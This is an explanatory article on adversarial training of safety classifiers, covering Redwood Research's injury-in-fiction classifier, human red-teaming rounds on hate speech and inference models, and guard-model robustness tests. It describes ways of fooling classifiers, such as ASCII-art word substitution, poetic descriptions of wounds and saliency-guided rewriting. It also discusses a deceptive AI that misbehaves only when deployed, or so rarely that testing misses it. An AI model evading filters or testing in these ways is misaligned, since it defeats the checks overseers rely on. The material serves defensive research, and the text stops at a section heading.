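# Adversarial training for high-reliability safety classifiers: human attackers, attack tools and the measurement of robustness

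## Why a classifier that is right on average can still be unsafe

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how harmful a text is, so that software can block texts that score too high. Developers use these classifiers to check both what users ask a language model and what the model writes back. To make a classifier harder to fool, developers can use adversarial training, in which people or programs search for harmful texts that the classifier misses, developers retrain it on those texts, and the search starts again. Much of the early work on this method dealt with image recognition. In 2021 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied it to a classifier built to detect physical injuries in fiction, with a target failure rate far lower than is usual in machine-learning research.

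### Scores and thresholds

Suppose a classifier must detect injuries in stories, and it gives six sentences the following hypothetical scores between 0 and 1.

| Sentence | Injury? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The blade opened his palm to the bone. | yes | 0.92 |
| She landed badly and could put no weight on the ankle. | yes | 0.40 |
| He fired at the guard, with the usual result. | yes | 0.04 |
| She punched the pillow until the feathers flew. | no | 0.30 |
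| The knife slid through the bread. | no | 0.06 |
| They ate supper in silence. | no | 0.001 |

The software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks only the cut palm. It misses two of the three injuries, a false negative rate of 67%, and blocks none of the harmless sentences, a false positive rate of zero. At 0.1, it also catches the ankle but wrongly blocks the pillow, so both rates are 33%. At 0.03, it catches every injury but wrongly blocks both the pillow and the bread knife, so the false negative rate is zero and the false positive rate is 67%.

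No threshold sorts all six correctly, because the gunshot scores lower than two harmless sentences. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developers have to change the scores themselves, which means more or better training. Redwood Research described a similar real case in a 2021 post about its project. In that passage, a narrator shoots at a man and the next sentence says only that the shot had the expected effect. The team's favourite classifier at the time let it through. Redwood also warned against reading a score as a probability, because a text that scored 10% was much less than 10% likely to contain an injury.

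How low to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used Redwood's classifier to filter a story-writing model. When the classifier blocked a sentence, the model wrote another, so false positives did little harm and the team could set the threshold for its first classifier at 0.00174. On ordinary test texts, that classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and blocked 25.5% of the harmless sentences. Readers who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The same false positive rate would do more harm in a customer service chatbot, which would refuse a quarter of its customers' innocent questions.

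### When one failure is too many

Two misses in 2,447 would be a very good result for a spam filter, because an unwanted advertisement wastes only a second or two of the reader's time. The reader reports it, and the next version of the filter catches it.

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) gave this reasoning a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most harm any single decision can do, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data, and T the total number of decisions it makes. Christiano argued that if developers keep retraining the system, its total shortfall against a well-behaved one grows no faster than ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision is therefore at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Such bounds have been proved for simpler models than neural networks, but for neural networks he had only a plausibility argument. The bound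 is useful only if ρ is small. If the harm from one bad decision can outweigh the value of all the good ones, the bound still holds but gives no useful assurance of safety.

Ziegler and colleagues use the term high-stakes reliability to mean avoiding any catastrophic failure while a system is in use. They define a high-stakes setting by a measure of average performance, which shows whether the system does its job, and a notion of catastrophic failure. In their project, they measured average performance by readers' preferences, and a catastrophe was an injury that the classifier passed as safe. The definition needs both parts because a classifier that blocked every text would never let an injury through, but nobody could use it.

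The definition also assumes that during training an overseer, such as a careful human reader, can recognise a catastrophe in any example. The overseer is too expensive to use after training, so the classifier serves as a cheaper substitute. Ziegler and colleagues imagine people closely examining a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the deployed system produces hundreds of millions.

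Much of this set-up comes from *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016). The overseer in that paper can judge invented situations as well as real ones, so the system can be trained to avoid catastrophes before it has any contact with the world.

### How failures escape ordinary training

Ordinary training adjusts a model until its average error on a sample of texts is low. The model can still fail on a dangerous input that looks unlike anything in the sample. Such inputs may appear when the system's users change or when somebody tries to fool it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an attack on chatbots that replaced a forbidden word with a picture of the word made of keyboard characters. The chatbots censored the word when it was written plainly but answered the request when the word was drawn, although both requests meant the same thing.

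A rare failure can also remain after training even when the inputs in deployment are no different from those in training. Suppose a classifier fails on one ordinary text in a million. If people check 50,000 texts during training, there is about a 5% chance that they see the failure even once, but over 300 million texts in deployment it will occur roughly 300 times. Even if they do see it, one example among 50,000 barely changes the average loss, so training does little to correct it.

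Reliability engineers count in "nines", where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the team wanted as many nines as possible on ordinary texts. By contrast, he said, a typical academic figure for robustness to attack on a standard set of photographs might be 50%. He said researchers tend to avoid tests that models nearly always pass, because such tests make it hard to tell one method from another.

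### Training against the worst case

In symbols, ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label and D the source of the examples. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the formula:

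$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each example, the attacker picks the change δ that gives the highest loss, and training picks the parameters that keep this loss small. If the remaining loss is close to zero, practically no attack in S works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. This is much better than a record of surviving known attacks, though it covers only S.

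For images, a program can use calculus to tackle the attacker's half of the problem. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, moves the image back into S if it has left, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks on the resulting images. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy, and the figure for small colour photographs was 46%.

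Their formula still averages over examples. A high-stakes setting wants something harsher, with no average in it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x\in A} L\big(\theta, x, y(x)\big)$$

A is now the set of all inputs that the classifier might have to face, and y(x) is the overseer's verdict on an input x. A constraint on average performance is also needed, because without it a classifier that blocked everything would be a perfect solution. For text, no one can search all of A, and no program can reliably compute y(x).

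### Small changes to pictures, and any text at all

In image research, S is usually tiny. A common rule lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. A person can hardly see the difference, so the altered image keeps the original's label, and a computer can produce millions of labelled attacks without anyone having to label them by hand. Even this restricted problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

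*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) proposed to drop the restriction. In the proposed contest, a model had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers could submit any picture. An attacker would win if the human judges all agreed that the picture showed a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle", or the other way round. The model could abstain when unsure, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A single confident mistake would defeat the model, and the large prize was for going 90 days without one. The rules thus treat any confident mistake as a catastrophe and measure average performance separately, much as Redwood's project did later.

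Safety classifiers for text face unrestricted attacks, in which an attacker may use any wording. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change a picture, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer and so does not fool the classifier. Harmful text needs no such limit because it is harmful whether or not it resembles some earlier text. Text is also made of separate words with no gradations between them, so the method of changing every pixel slightly does not carry over directly.

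The labels can also be unreliable, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Many researchers use another language model to judge what is harmful. Rando and colleagues argue that such judges perform worse than people, and that a filter built like the judge can score almost perfectly while both miss the same harmful texts. People are not infallible judges either. Redwood Research chose physical injury because ordinary readers can usually recognize it, but its rules still had to exclude damage to skeletons and robots, and labellers then asked about vampires.

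### The training loop

With a human overseer and an unlimited choice of texts, adversarial training becomes a cycle of work:

1. The developers train a classifier on labelled texts from ordinary use.
2. Attackers, who may be people, programs or people with software to help them, look for harmful texts that the classifier scores as harmless.
3. People read what the attackers found and label it, because a text that got a low score may simply be harmless.
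4. The developers retrain on the old and new texts together, and the attackers start on the new version.

Ziegler and colleagues ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different kind of attack. When people carried out the attacks, a text counted as a successful attack if the classifier scored it below 0.05 and its writer believed it described an injury.

Christiano's 2016 essay describes an idealised version of the loop that provably works. Before every real use, this version searches all possible situations, adds any catastrophe to the training data, and repeats until none is left. A competent learner needs only a limited number of repetitions, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially, which makes the search impractical. Christiano therefore replaced the search with an adversary that gets N attempts. The developers choose N and deploy the system once the adversary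 has failed N times in a row.

The approach depends on a hope, which Christiano stated openly, that if the adversary cannot find a catastrophe, none will occur in the real world either. Unlike the formula of Mądry and colleagues, which gives a guarantee for a defined set of attacks, the loop gives evidence only about these attackers and the time they had. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and would not be enough on its own. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that held up against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, which supports some caution. It also lists lower accuracy on normal inputs as a known drawback of adversarial training.

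### Why alignment researchers cared about injuries in fan fiction

Christiano, in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, divides the risk from advanced AI into two problems. The first is that people may be unable to tell that an AI's plan is terrible until they have carried it out. The second, the treacherous turn, is that an AI may behave well during training and turn on people once it is deployed or becomes too capable for them to correct. Adversarial training is a possible remedy for the second problem. Developers would run the AI through many simulated situations that look like a real chance to seize power, and if it tried to do so, they would correct it with no harm done. Christiano had proposed the injury project and sat on Redwood's board, and he warned readers that this might bias him.

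A deceptive AI could exploit both of the ways failures escape training. Ziegler told Filan that such an AI could wait for an unmistakable sign that it was out of training. If it could find no such sign, it could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably not happen during testing but probably would during a long deployment. To rule out both, people have to search for strange inputs and measure very small failure rates.

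Redwood Research described the long-term task as using a slow, trusted check for some forbidden behaviour, such as deceiving the AI's creators, to build a fast classifier that errs on the side of caution. The team expected the eventual methods to need more capable models than it had, but saw a case for starting early so that somebody would know how to enforce worst-case limits on the most powerful systems at each stage of AI progress.

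The largest gap in the analogy is oversight. Any attentive reader can tell that a character has lost a hand, but a powerful AI might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. In 2016, Christiano proposed using a judge made up of people and AI together, which would be more competent than the system being trained. The injury project deliberately did not address this problem.

A classifier that overlooks a stabbing does so by mistake, while the AI in Christiano's scenario acts knowingly. Redwood Research tried at first to account for this difference by not counting a failure if the story-writing model had also failed to understand that somebody was hurt. The team was unsure about this rule. One could just as well want a cautious classifier to block whatever it does not understand.

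## Training in rounds against unaided human attackers

The simplest attacker for this loop is a person who can see the classifier's verdict and has no other help. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used such attackers to train a classifier that detects offensive chat messages. They borrowed the idea from software security, where some people write programs and others look for vulnerabilities in them. Within two years, other researchers had run the same loop on hate speech and reading tasks. The manual round of Redwood's injury project also used unaided attackers. The classifiers in these early studies were small by today's standards, so their scores are outdated, but the studies are still useful because the researchers measured what changed after every round.

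### One round, step by step

Dinan and colleagues started with a classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier would pass as safe but that would not be acceptable "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers saw the verdict on each message and had one more try if the classifier caught it. Each worker could earn up to five points by fooling the classifier. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the team added nine harmless chat messages for each one and retrained the classifier on everything collected so far. Workers then attacked the new version. From the second round on, a message counted only if it fooled both the new classifier and the original one.

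*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) added human checks of the attackers' successes. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a claim about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each attacker received a passage and one of these labels, wrote a claim to fit, and saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the attacker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. After fooling the model, the attacker explained why it had probably failed, and two other people judged the claim. If they disagreed, a third person broke the tie. The team discarded examples on which the attacker and checkers could not agree, and paid the bonus only for confirmed successes.

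### Why other people have to confirm the label

The easiest way to appear to fool a classifier is to write something that isn't clearly harmful. If an attacker calls a vaguely rude remark hateful and the classifier labels it harmless, the classifier may well be right.

Attackers' labelling mistakes matter more as the classifier improves. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 texts as harmful, but careful readers would judge 50 of them harmless, and the classifier correctly passes those 50. If it misses 20% of the other 950, the attackers have 190 real successes and 50 false ones. If it misses only 1%, they have about 10 real successes and the same 50 false ones, so five out of six apparent successes are labelling mistakes. Retraining on all 60 would mostly teach the classifier to block harmless texts.

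In round one of Nie and colleagues' study, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of submissions, or 18.3% counting only those where other people confirmed the writer's label. In round two the figures were 16.6% and 8.1%, so about half of the apparent successes were not confirmed. Models trained on confirmed examples did far better than models trained on the same number of unconfirmed ones, which did no better than chance when the examples came from later rounds.

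Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used a stricter rule in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. At least three people labelled each example without seeing the writer's label. They kept the example if all three agreed, or if four of five agreed after two more people had labelled it. This removed 30% of the examples that people wrote with no model to fool and 37% of those they wrote to fool a regularly retrained model.

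Confirming labels cannot fix a vague definition, though. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected attacks on a German hate speech classifier and told their writers to avoid borderline cases. In the first round, writers and checkers still disagreed on 208 of 2,175 texts. Many of the disputes were about the rules, such as whether hostility towards French migrants counts as hate speech, or whether a text counts if it quotes a slur without giving an opinion of it. The researchers settled each case themselves and rewrote the guidelines.

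Agreement between annotators can also fall over time. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) employed 20 trained annotators to attack an English hate speech classifier over four rounds. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.82 in round two to 0.52 in round four. By then the annotators were taking inspiration from real hate forums and writing more veiled hostility, which the classifier missed much more often than open threats (46% against 18% over the whole project). A strict rule on agreement therefore tends to remove the subtle cases that are most needed for training the classifier.

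### What the fooling rate measures

The fooling rate is the share of attackers' submissions that the model gets wrong. It fell in all of these projects.

| Study | Task | Rounds | Examples | Who confirmed the labels | Fooling rate by round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | Offensive chat messages | 3, plus 1 within conversations | 3,000, plus 3,000 | Nobody, systematically | 74%, 31%, 18%; then 77% within conversations |
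| Nie and colleagues | Inference, three labels | 3 | About 169,000 | Two people, a third for ties | 18.3%, 8.1%, 8.6% (confirmed only) |
| Vidgen and colleagues | English hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | One to five people, then experts | 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8%, 27.7% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Inference, two labels | 20 | 11,000 per method | Three to five people | Falls as the model is retrained |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | German hate speech | 4 | 10,996 | One person, then an expert | 41.3% in round one, 31.3% for new texts in round four |

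The rate in these columns depends on the attackers and on what the rules let them do. Both change between rounds, so an improvement in the rate does not by itself show that the classifier became safer.

The last round run by Dinan and colleagues shows how much the rules of attack matter. Workers first attacked with single messages, and by round three their average score had fallen from 4.56 points out of 5 to 1.6. The team retrained the classifier on that round's attacks too, then let workers reply within a conversation. Their average rose to 2.89 despite the extra training, because a sentence that is harmless on its own can be cruel as a reply. One of the team's examples is "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in answer to somebody who asks whether to hurt themselves.

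Attackers also get better with practice, which raises the rate. For this reason, Vidgen and colleagues thought that their falling rate understated the classifier's progress, but their breakdown by label is less encouraging. The classifier wrongly flagged 64.6% of the harmless entries in round one, then 38.9%, 20.5% and 23.7% in the next three rounds. It missed 49.2% of the hateful entries in round one, then 29.7%, 35.1% and 31.7%. (These figures follow the paper's table. Its prose swaps the two labels, which doesn't fit the number of entries of each kind.) So after round two, all of the improvement in the overall rate came from fewer false positives. Harder attacks may explain why the misses stopped falling. Still, anyone who cares mainly about harmful texts getting through would have learned little from the overall rate.

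A fixed set of attacks gives a fairer comparison, since every model faces the same texts. On the test set from round four, the classifier that Vidgen and colleagues had trained before any attacks scored 60.9, and the one trained on three rounds of attacks scored 76.0. These are macro F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches:

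$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "hate" and the F1 for "not hate", here out of 100.

To test whether the attacks themselves mattered or just the extra data, Dinan and colleagues had other workers write a fixed set of 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat. A classifier trained on those messages reached an F1 of 41.8 on the collected attacks, while one trained on 3,000 successful attacks reached 67.6. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, against 1.2% of the attacks in round three, so a list of swear words would be little help in detecting the attacks. The attacks also relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

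Vidgen and colleagues also ran their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases for particular weaknesses, such as failing to recognise a negated insult. Accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. They cautioned that the test was not fully independent, because in round two they had given annotators a list of known weak points that overlapped with those in HateCheck. Passing the test also shows only that a classifier lacks the weaknesses HateCheck covers.

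Some annotators also found a sentence that fooled the classifier and submitted it repeatedly with a different group's name in it, until the team banned such templates. The classifier's scores dropped substantially when the team tested it on text from annotators whose writing it had never seen. From then on, people who had written none of the training data wrote about half of each test set.

### When adversarial data makes a model worse

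A model trained on attacks may learn its attackers' habits and get worse on other inputs. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They had crowdworkers write questions about the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Some, chosen at random, earned a bonus for each question that a model answered wrongly, and the others wrote questions with no model involved. They then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

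Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better than models trained on ordinary questions on adversarial tests built by other researchers, but usually did worse on twelve outside datasets. With BERT, one of the three models in the study, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the twelve, and by more than ten percentage points on six. On a biomedical dataset, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on successful attacks.

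The likely reason is that attackers stop writing the kinds of questions the model already handles. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus stopped asking about them. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. A training set made up only of successful attacks therefore underrepresents the questions the model could already answer. Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random selection of the attackers' questions, including the failed ones, and these models usually did better than models trained on the successes alone. This suggests that keeping the failed attacks is a simple way to improve the training set.

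Keeping the original data brings a bigger improvement. RoBERTa, another of the models, answered 41.4% of the original validation questions exactly right after training on successful attacks alone. Adding the 23,100 original training questions raised this to 72.6%, close to the 73.5% it reached after training on the original questions alone. Mixing also narrowed the gap on the outside datasets but did not always close it. Nie and colleagues also mixed old and new data, and found that adding three rounds of attacks barely lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on two standard inference tests.

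Mixing did not fully protect the classifier of Dinan and colleagues. Over three rounds, its F1 on Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. It caught more of the offensive comments (86%, up from 82%), but its precision fell from 85% to 71%. The classifier had become more likely to flag comments, much as it would with a lower threshold, and that alone may explain some of its new resistance to attack.

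Kaushik and colleagues had tested only one round, against models that never changed. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the benefits take longer to appear, so they ran 20 rounds with three groups of workers. One group wrote examples without a model, one attacked a fixed model, and one attacked a model that the team retrained after each round, about once a day. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages. Researchers wrote 1,000 test examples that were meant to be hard but not aimed at any model, and the team dropped 21 whose labels were unclear.

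For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. Then its benefit levelled off while the adversarial data kept helping. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the retrained opponent was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people, and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged them worth the money. When they trained a newer type of model on the same data, the advantage shrank to about 16% fewer errors, so part of the benefit was specific to the model that people had attacked.

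This only partly answers Kaushik and colleagues. On outside datasets, all of the 20-round models did about as well as the model they had started from. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proved that in an idealised version of the loop, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. This doesn't rule out the later gains that Wallace and colleagues saw, though those came from only ten passages.

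The objection is weaker for a safety classifier than for a question-answering system. People will attack the classifier once it is in use, so a gain on other people's attacks is a large part of what its developers want. They can accept some loss on ordinary text if they measure it. The trade-off in Goldzycher and colleagues' results looks reasonable. Four rounds raised macro F1 by 18 to 20 points on their own attacks and on the German HateCheck, and lowered it slightly on ordinary web data.

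However, the results depended on which rounds the team trained on. The fourth round consisted mostly of existing texts that annotators had edited just enough to reverse the correct label. When the team added 800 examples from that round alone to the original training data, the share of direct threats that the classifier caught in HateCheck fell from 94% to 56%. With all four rounds in the training data, it was 94% again. Training on one batch of attacks can make a classifier miss threats as basic as "I will hurt you", and a team that looked only at its fooling rate would not notice.

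### Retests from 2025 and 2026

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) ran the classifiers from each round of Vidgen and colleagues' project on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, none of them written to fool a classifier. The average macro F1 was 0.60 for the round-one classifier and 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59 for its successors. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that the researchers only prompted, scored 0.71. When they replaced ordinary words with newly coined synonyms, the round-four classifier changed its verdict more often than the round-one classifier (6.5% against 3.5%). These results are disappointing for a project that had employed trained attackers for four months. The study tested the effect of changing language, not resistance to attack, but it shows that the 95% score on HateCheck was a poor guide to performance on everyday posts.

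*Guard models*, the ready-made safety classifiers that developers place around chatbots, have a related weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts, the best of the models tested, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The new set is small and may be harder, but Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points on it, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The paper suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts in training, a problem that newly written attacks avoid.

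More variety in the training data does not reliably solve the problem. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models on additional kinds of safety data and tested them on kinds of failure absent from their training data. Detection improved for some kinds of failure but stayed the same or got worse for others.

The most direct recent test with persistent human attackers targeted a language model, GPT-5-Mini. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers tried to make the model break instructions that should have taken priority over theirs, refining their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% after it had been trained to keep to such instructions, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked its output. The success rate fell even though the workers made more attempts per task against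 the two defended systems. The tasks came from the same collection as the training data, so the drop may be smaller on other tasks.

Newer projects often use a program as the attacker but keep the precautions learned from the human rounds. *DARWIN* (2026) retrains a guard model on disguised prompts together with the undisguised originals, and *RvB* (2026) checks after each update for forgotten attacks and false positives. Programs are much faster than people, but their writing can be less varied. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had language models write toxic texts and used them to train systems that rewrite such texts politely. These systems did up to 30% worse than ones trained on human writing, because the models repeated the same few insults. People write more varied text but take longer. By the second round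 of *Adversarial NLI*, each confirmed success took almost six minutes on average.

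## People with software help: the injury classifier experiment

People need more time to find each failure as a classifier improves. Ziegler and colleagues noted that most earlier projects had not faced this difficulty, because they had chosen tasks on which unaided people could easily fool the model. Redwood's injury classifier became harder to fool after its first adversarial training, so the team gave its attackers a tool that highlights influential words and suggests replacements.

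### A story writer and its filter

The experiment used two language models, a generator that writes stories and a classifier that checks them. The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a freely available model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood trained further (fine-tuned) on stories from a 300-gigabyte archive of the website fanfiction.net. The generator reads a three-sentence excerpt (the prompt) and writes one more sentence (the completion). The team called a prompt together with its completion a snippet.

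The classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, has 304 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the generator. It scores each snippet for whether the completion introduces an injury. If the score is above the threshold, the generator tries again, up to 100 times. If all 100 fail, the system outputs nothing.

Early in the project, the team mistakenly fine-tuned the generator on only a small part of the archive, taking the files in alphabetical order, so it learned a great deal from fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler told Filan that correcting this would have been annoying, because all the data collected so far used its completions. He accepted that tests on ordinary text might cover only a particular kind of injury.

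The team trained the classifier with SiFT, a method that slightly disturbs the inputs during training so that small changes affect the score less. It resembles the method Mądry and colleagues used to train image classifiers. It offers limited protection here because attackers can also make large changes when they rewrite a sentence. For each stage, the team trained 25 classifiers with different settings and random starting points, then kept the one that missed the fewest injuries when all 25 were about equally strict.

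The usual loss function fits a cautious filter poorly. For an injurious snippet with score p, the loss is −log p, so doubling the score always brings the same reward:

$$\log\frac{1.0}{0.5} = \log\frac{0.02}{0.01} = \log 2$$

With a threshold just under 0.02, raising a score from 0.01 to 0.02 lets the classifier block an injury it would have missed, while raising a score from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing. Ziegler and colleagues designed several loss functions that put more weight on scores near the threshold. The resulting classifiers behaved much like those trained with the standard loss, and the team went back to using it.

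### What counts as an injury

Labellers worked from a written rule. A snippet is injurious if, on its most natural reading, the completion introduces a new injury to a living person or animal. It is also injurious if the completion reveals that an injury in the prompt was worse than the prompt suggested. The harm must have begun by the end of the completion and be at least as bad as something that "would leave a bruise or a cut". Illness and death count as injuries.

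The rule concerns only what the completion adds. Suppose a prompt describes a soldier with a bullet in his leg. The snippet is harmless if the completion has him ask for water, but probably injurious if it has a doctor reach for a saw.

Because the rule covers implied injuries, a completion can break it without using any violent words. In one snippet that a contractor wrote with the tool, John tells Sara that if he manages to wound a man, he will text her about the weather. In the completion, John texts her that it will snow. This implies that the man is hurt, but to detect it, a classifier has to connect the forecast with John's promise three sentences earlier.

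Ziegler told Filan that he regretted making the definition so broad. He would have preferred to judge the classifier by a narrow definition of catastrophe, while training it to block a wider set of doubtful cases as a margin of safety. Instead, the researchers used the same broad definition in training and testing, so the classifier's failures included many snippets that careful readers might disagree about.

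### The labellers and the data

More than 100 people labelled snippets, though 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood found the labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, the data-labelling company Surge AI and a Facebook post. New labellers first had to match the staff's answers on ten snippets. Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and they didn't know whether a snippet came from an ordinary story or an attack.

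Most training snippets (89%) had one labeller each, and the rest had at least two. When labellers disagreed, the team used the label from Redwood's staff if there was one, and otherwise the most common label. It broke ties in favour of the more injurious label. The team also trained the classifier to treat "Unsure" as injurious.

For the test data, two people labelled each snippet and a more trusted person settled disagreements. The two disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary snippets and 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Most ordinary snippets contain nothing like an injury, so they are easy to agree on, but disagreeing on one adversarial snippet in ten is a lot for a task that Redwood chose because ordinary readers could judge it. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, the test labellers had no "Unsure" option, and they answered "Yes" to many borderline attacks.

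Labellers found injuries in only about 2.4% of random snippets from the archive. To get more examples for training, the team wrote search rules. One rule looked for the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword, as long as no food such as bread appeared. The team then replaced the story's next sentence with one from the generator and sent the result to the labellers.

| Training data | Snippets | Share labelled injurious | Injurious snippets, roughly |
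|---|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts with generated completions | 166,210 | 10% | 16,600 |
| Manual attacks | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Automatic paraphrases of attacks | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

The manual attackers were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, but labellers agreed about fewer than half of them. *Adversarial NLI* had the same problem with its unconfirmed successes. Redwood kept the harmless snippets in the training data with corrected labels, so the classifier could learn from them what to let through.

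To compare the three kinds of attack, Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers. They trained the first only on story excerpts and added one more row of the table to the training data for each of the others. For every adversarial snippet they added, they removed a random story excerpt, so all four training sets had 166,210 snippets. The last set had about 147,300 story excerpts and 18,910 snippets from attacks. These replacements raised the number of injurious snippets from about 16,600 to about 21,000, so some of any improvement could come from training on more injuries of any kind.

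The team worried that the classifier would learn little from such a small share of attacks, so they tried including each attack three to five times. This made almost no difference.

### From a blank page to a rewriting tool

In the manual round, attackers wrote a prompt and a completion from scratch in separate boxes on a web page. They could check the classifier's score as they wrote and submit a snippet once its score fell below 0.05. Dinan and colleagues had shown their workers only the classifier's verdict. With a score, attackers could see whether a change had helped even when the classifier still caught the snippet.

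The cut-off of 0.05 was lenient, because the team set thresholds near 0.002 when it used its classifiers as filters. A snippet with a score of 0.03 counted as a successful attack even though the filter would have blocked it. Partway through the round, the team switched to a classifier trained on the attacks so far, to encourage variety. Kelsey Piper also organised a party to collect more examples.

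Surge AI supplied many of the attackers and found that the best ones had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed. One tactic that worked was to mention something that had to happen to prevent an injury, then say that it hadn't happened. Another was to describe a wound in poetic language.

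The rewriting tool kept the live score and the cut-off and added three kinds of help. First, it gave attackers a snippet containing an injury instead of an empty page, and they had to lower the snippet's score while keeping the injury. Filan asked whether starting from snippets might leave other kinds of attack unexplored. Ziegler agreed that the contractors had probably not covered the full range, but thought staying close to real stories was useful for reliability on ordinary text.

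The tool also highlighted in yellow the words most likely to affect the score. (Strictly, it worked with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. If s is the classifier's score and eᵢ the embedding of token i, the strength of the highlighting is

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

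This is the size of the gradient, which measures how much a small shift in the token's embedding could change the score. The size alone doesn't show which direction of shift would raise or lower the score. Swapping one word for another also changes the embedding a lot, so the gradient may predict the effect poorly. Ziegler called the highlighting a rough guide to which words were worth trying.

The menu of replacements gave more exact information. When an attacker clicked on a token, a second language model, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, proposed plausible replacements. The tool sorted them by the score the snippet would have with each one, lowest first. Clicking between two tokens brought up words to insert. The paper's picture of the interface shows a menu over a fight scene with Blackbeard, offering "scythe", "machete", "mace" and "spear". Attackers could also ignore the suggestions and type their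 own text.

They could even write completions that GPT-Neo would be very unlikely to produce, although the classifier's only job was to filter GPT-Neo's output. In a May 2022 post, Redwood Research explained that limiting attackers to realistic completions would have slowed them down considerably. The team also wanted the filter to work in the rare situations where a deceptive AI might change its behaviour.

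The team had asked contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping the snippet injurious. As a result, most of their attacks were borderline cases of injury, according to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team later wished it had rewarded them for the most blatant injuries instead.

### Hill-climbing with a person in charge of the meaning

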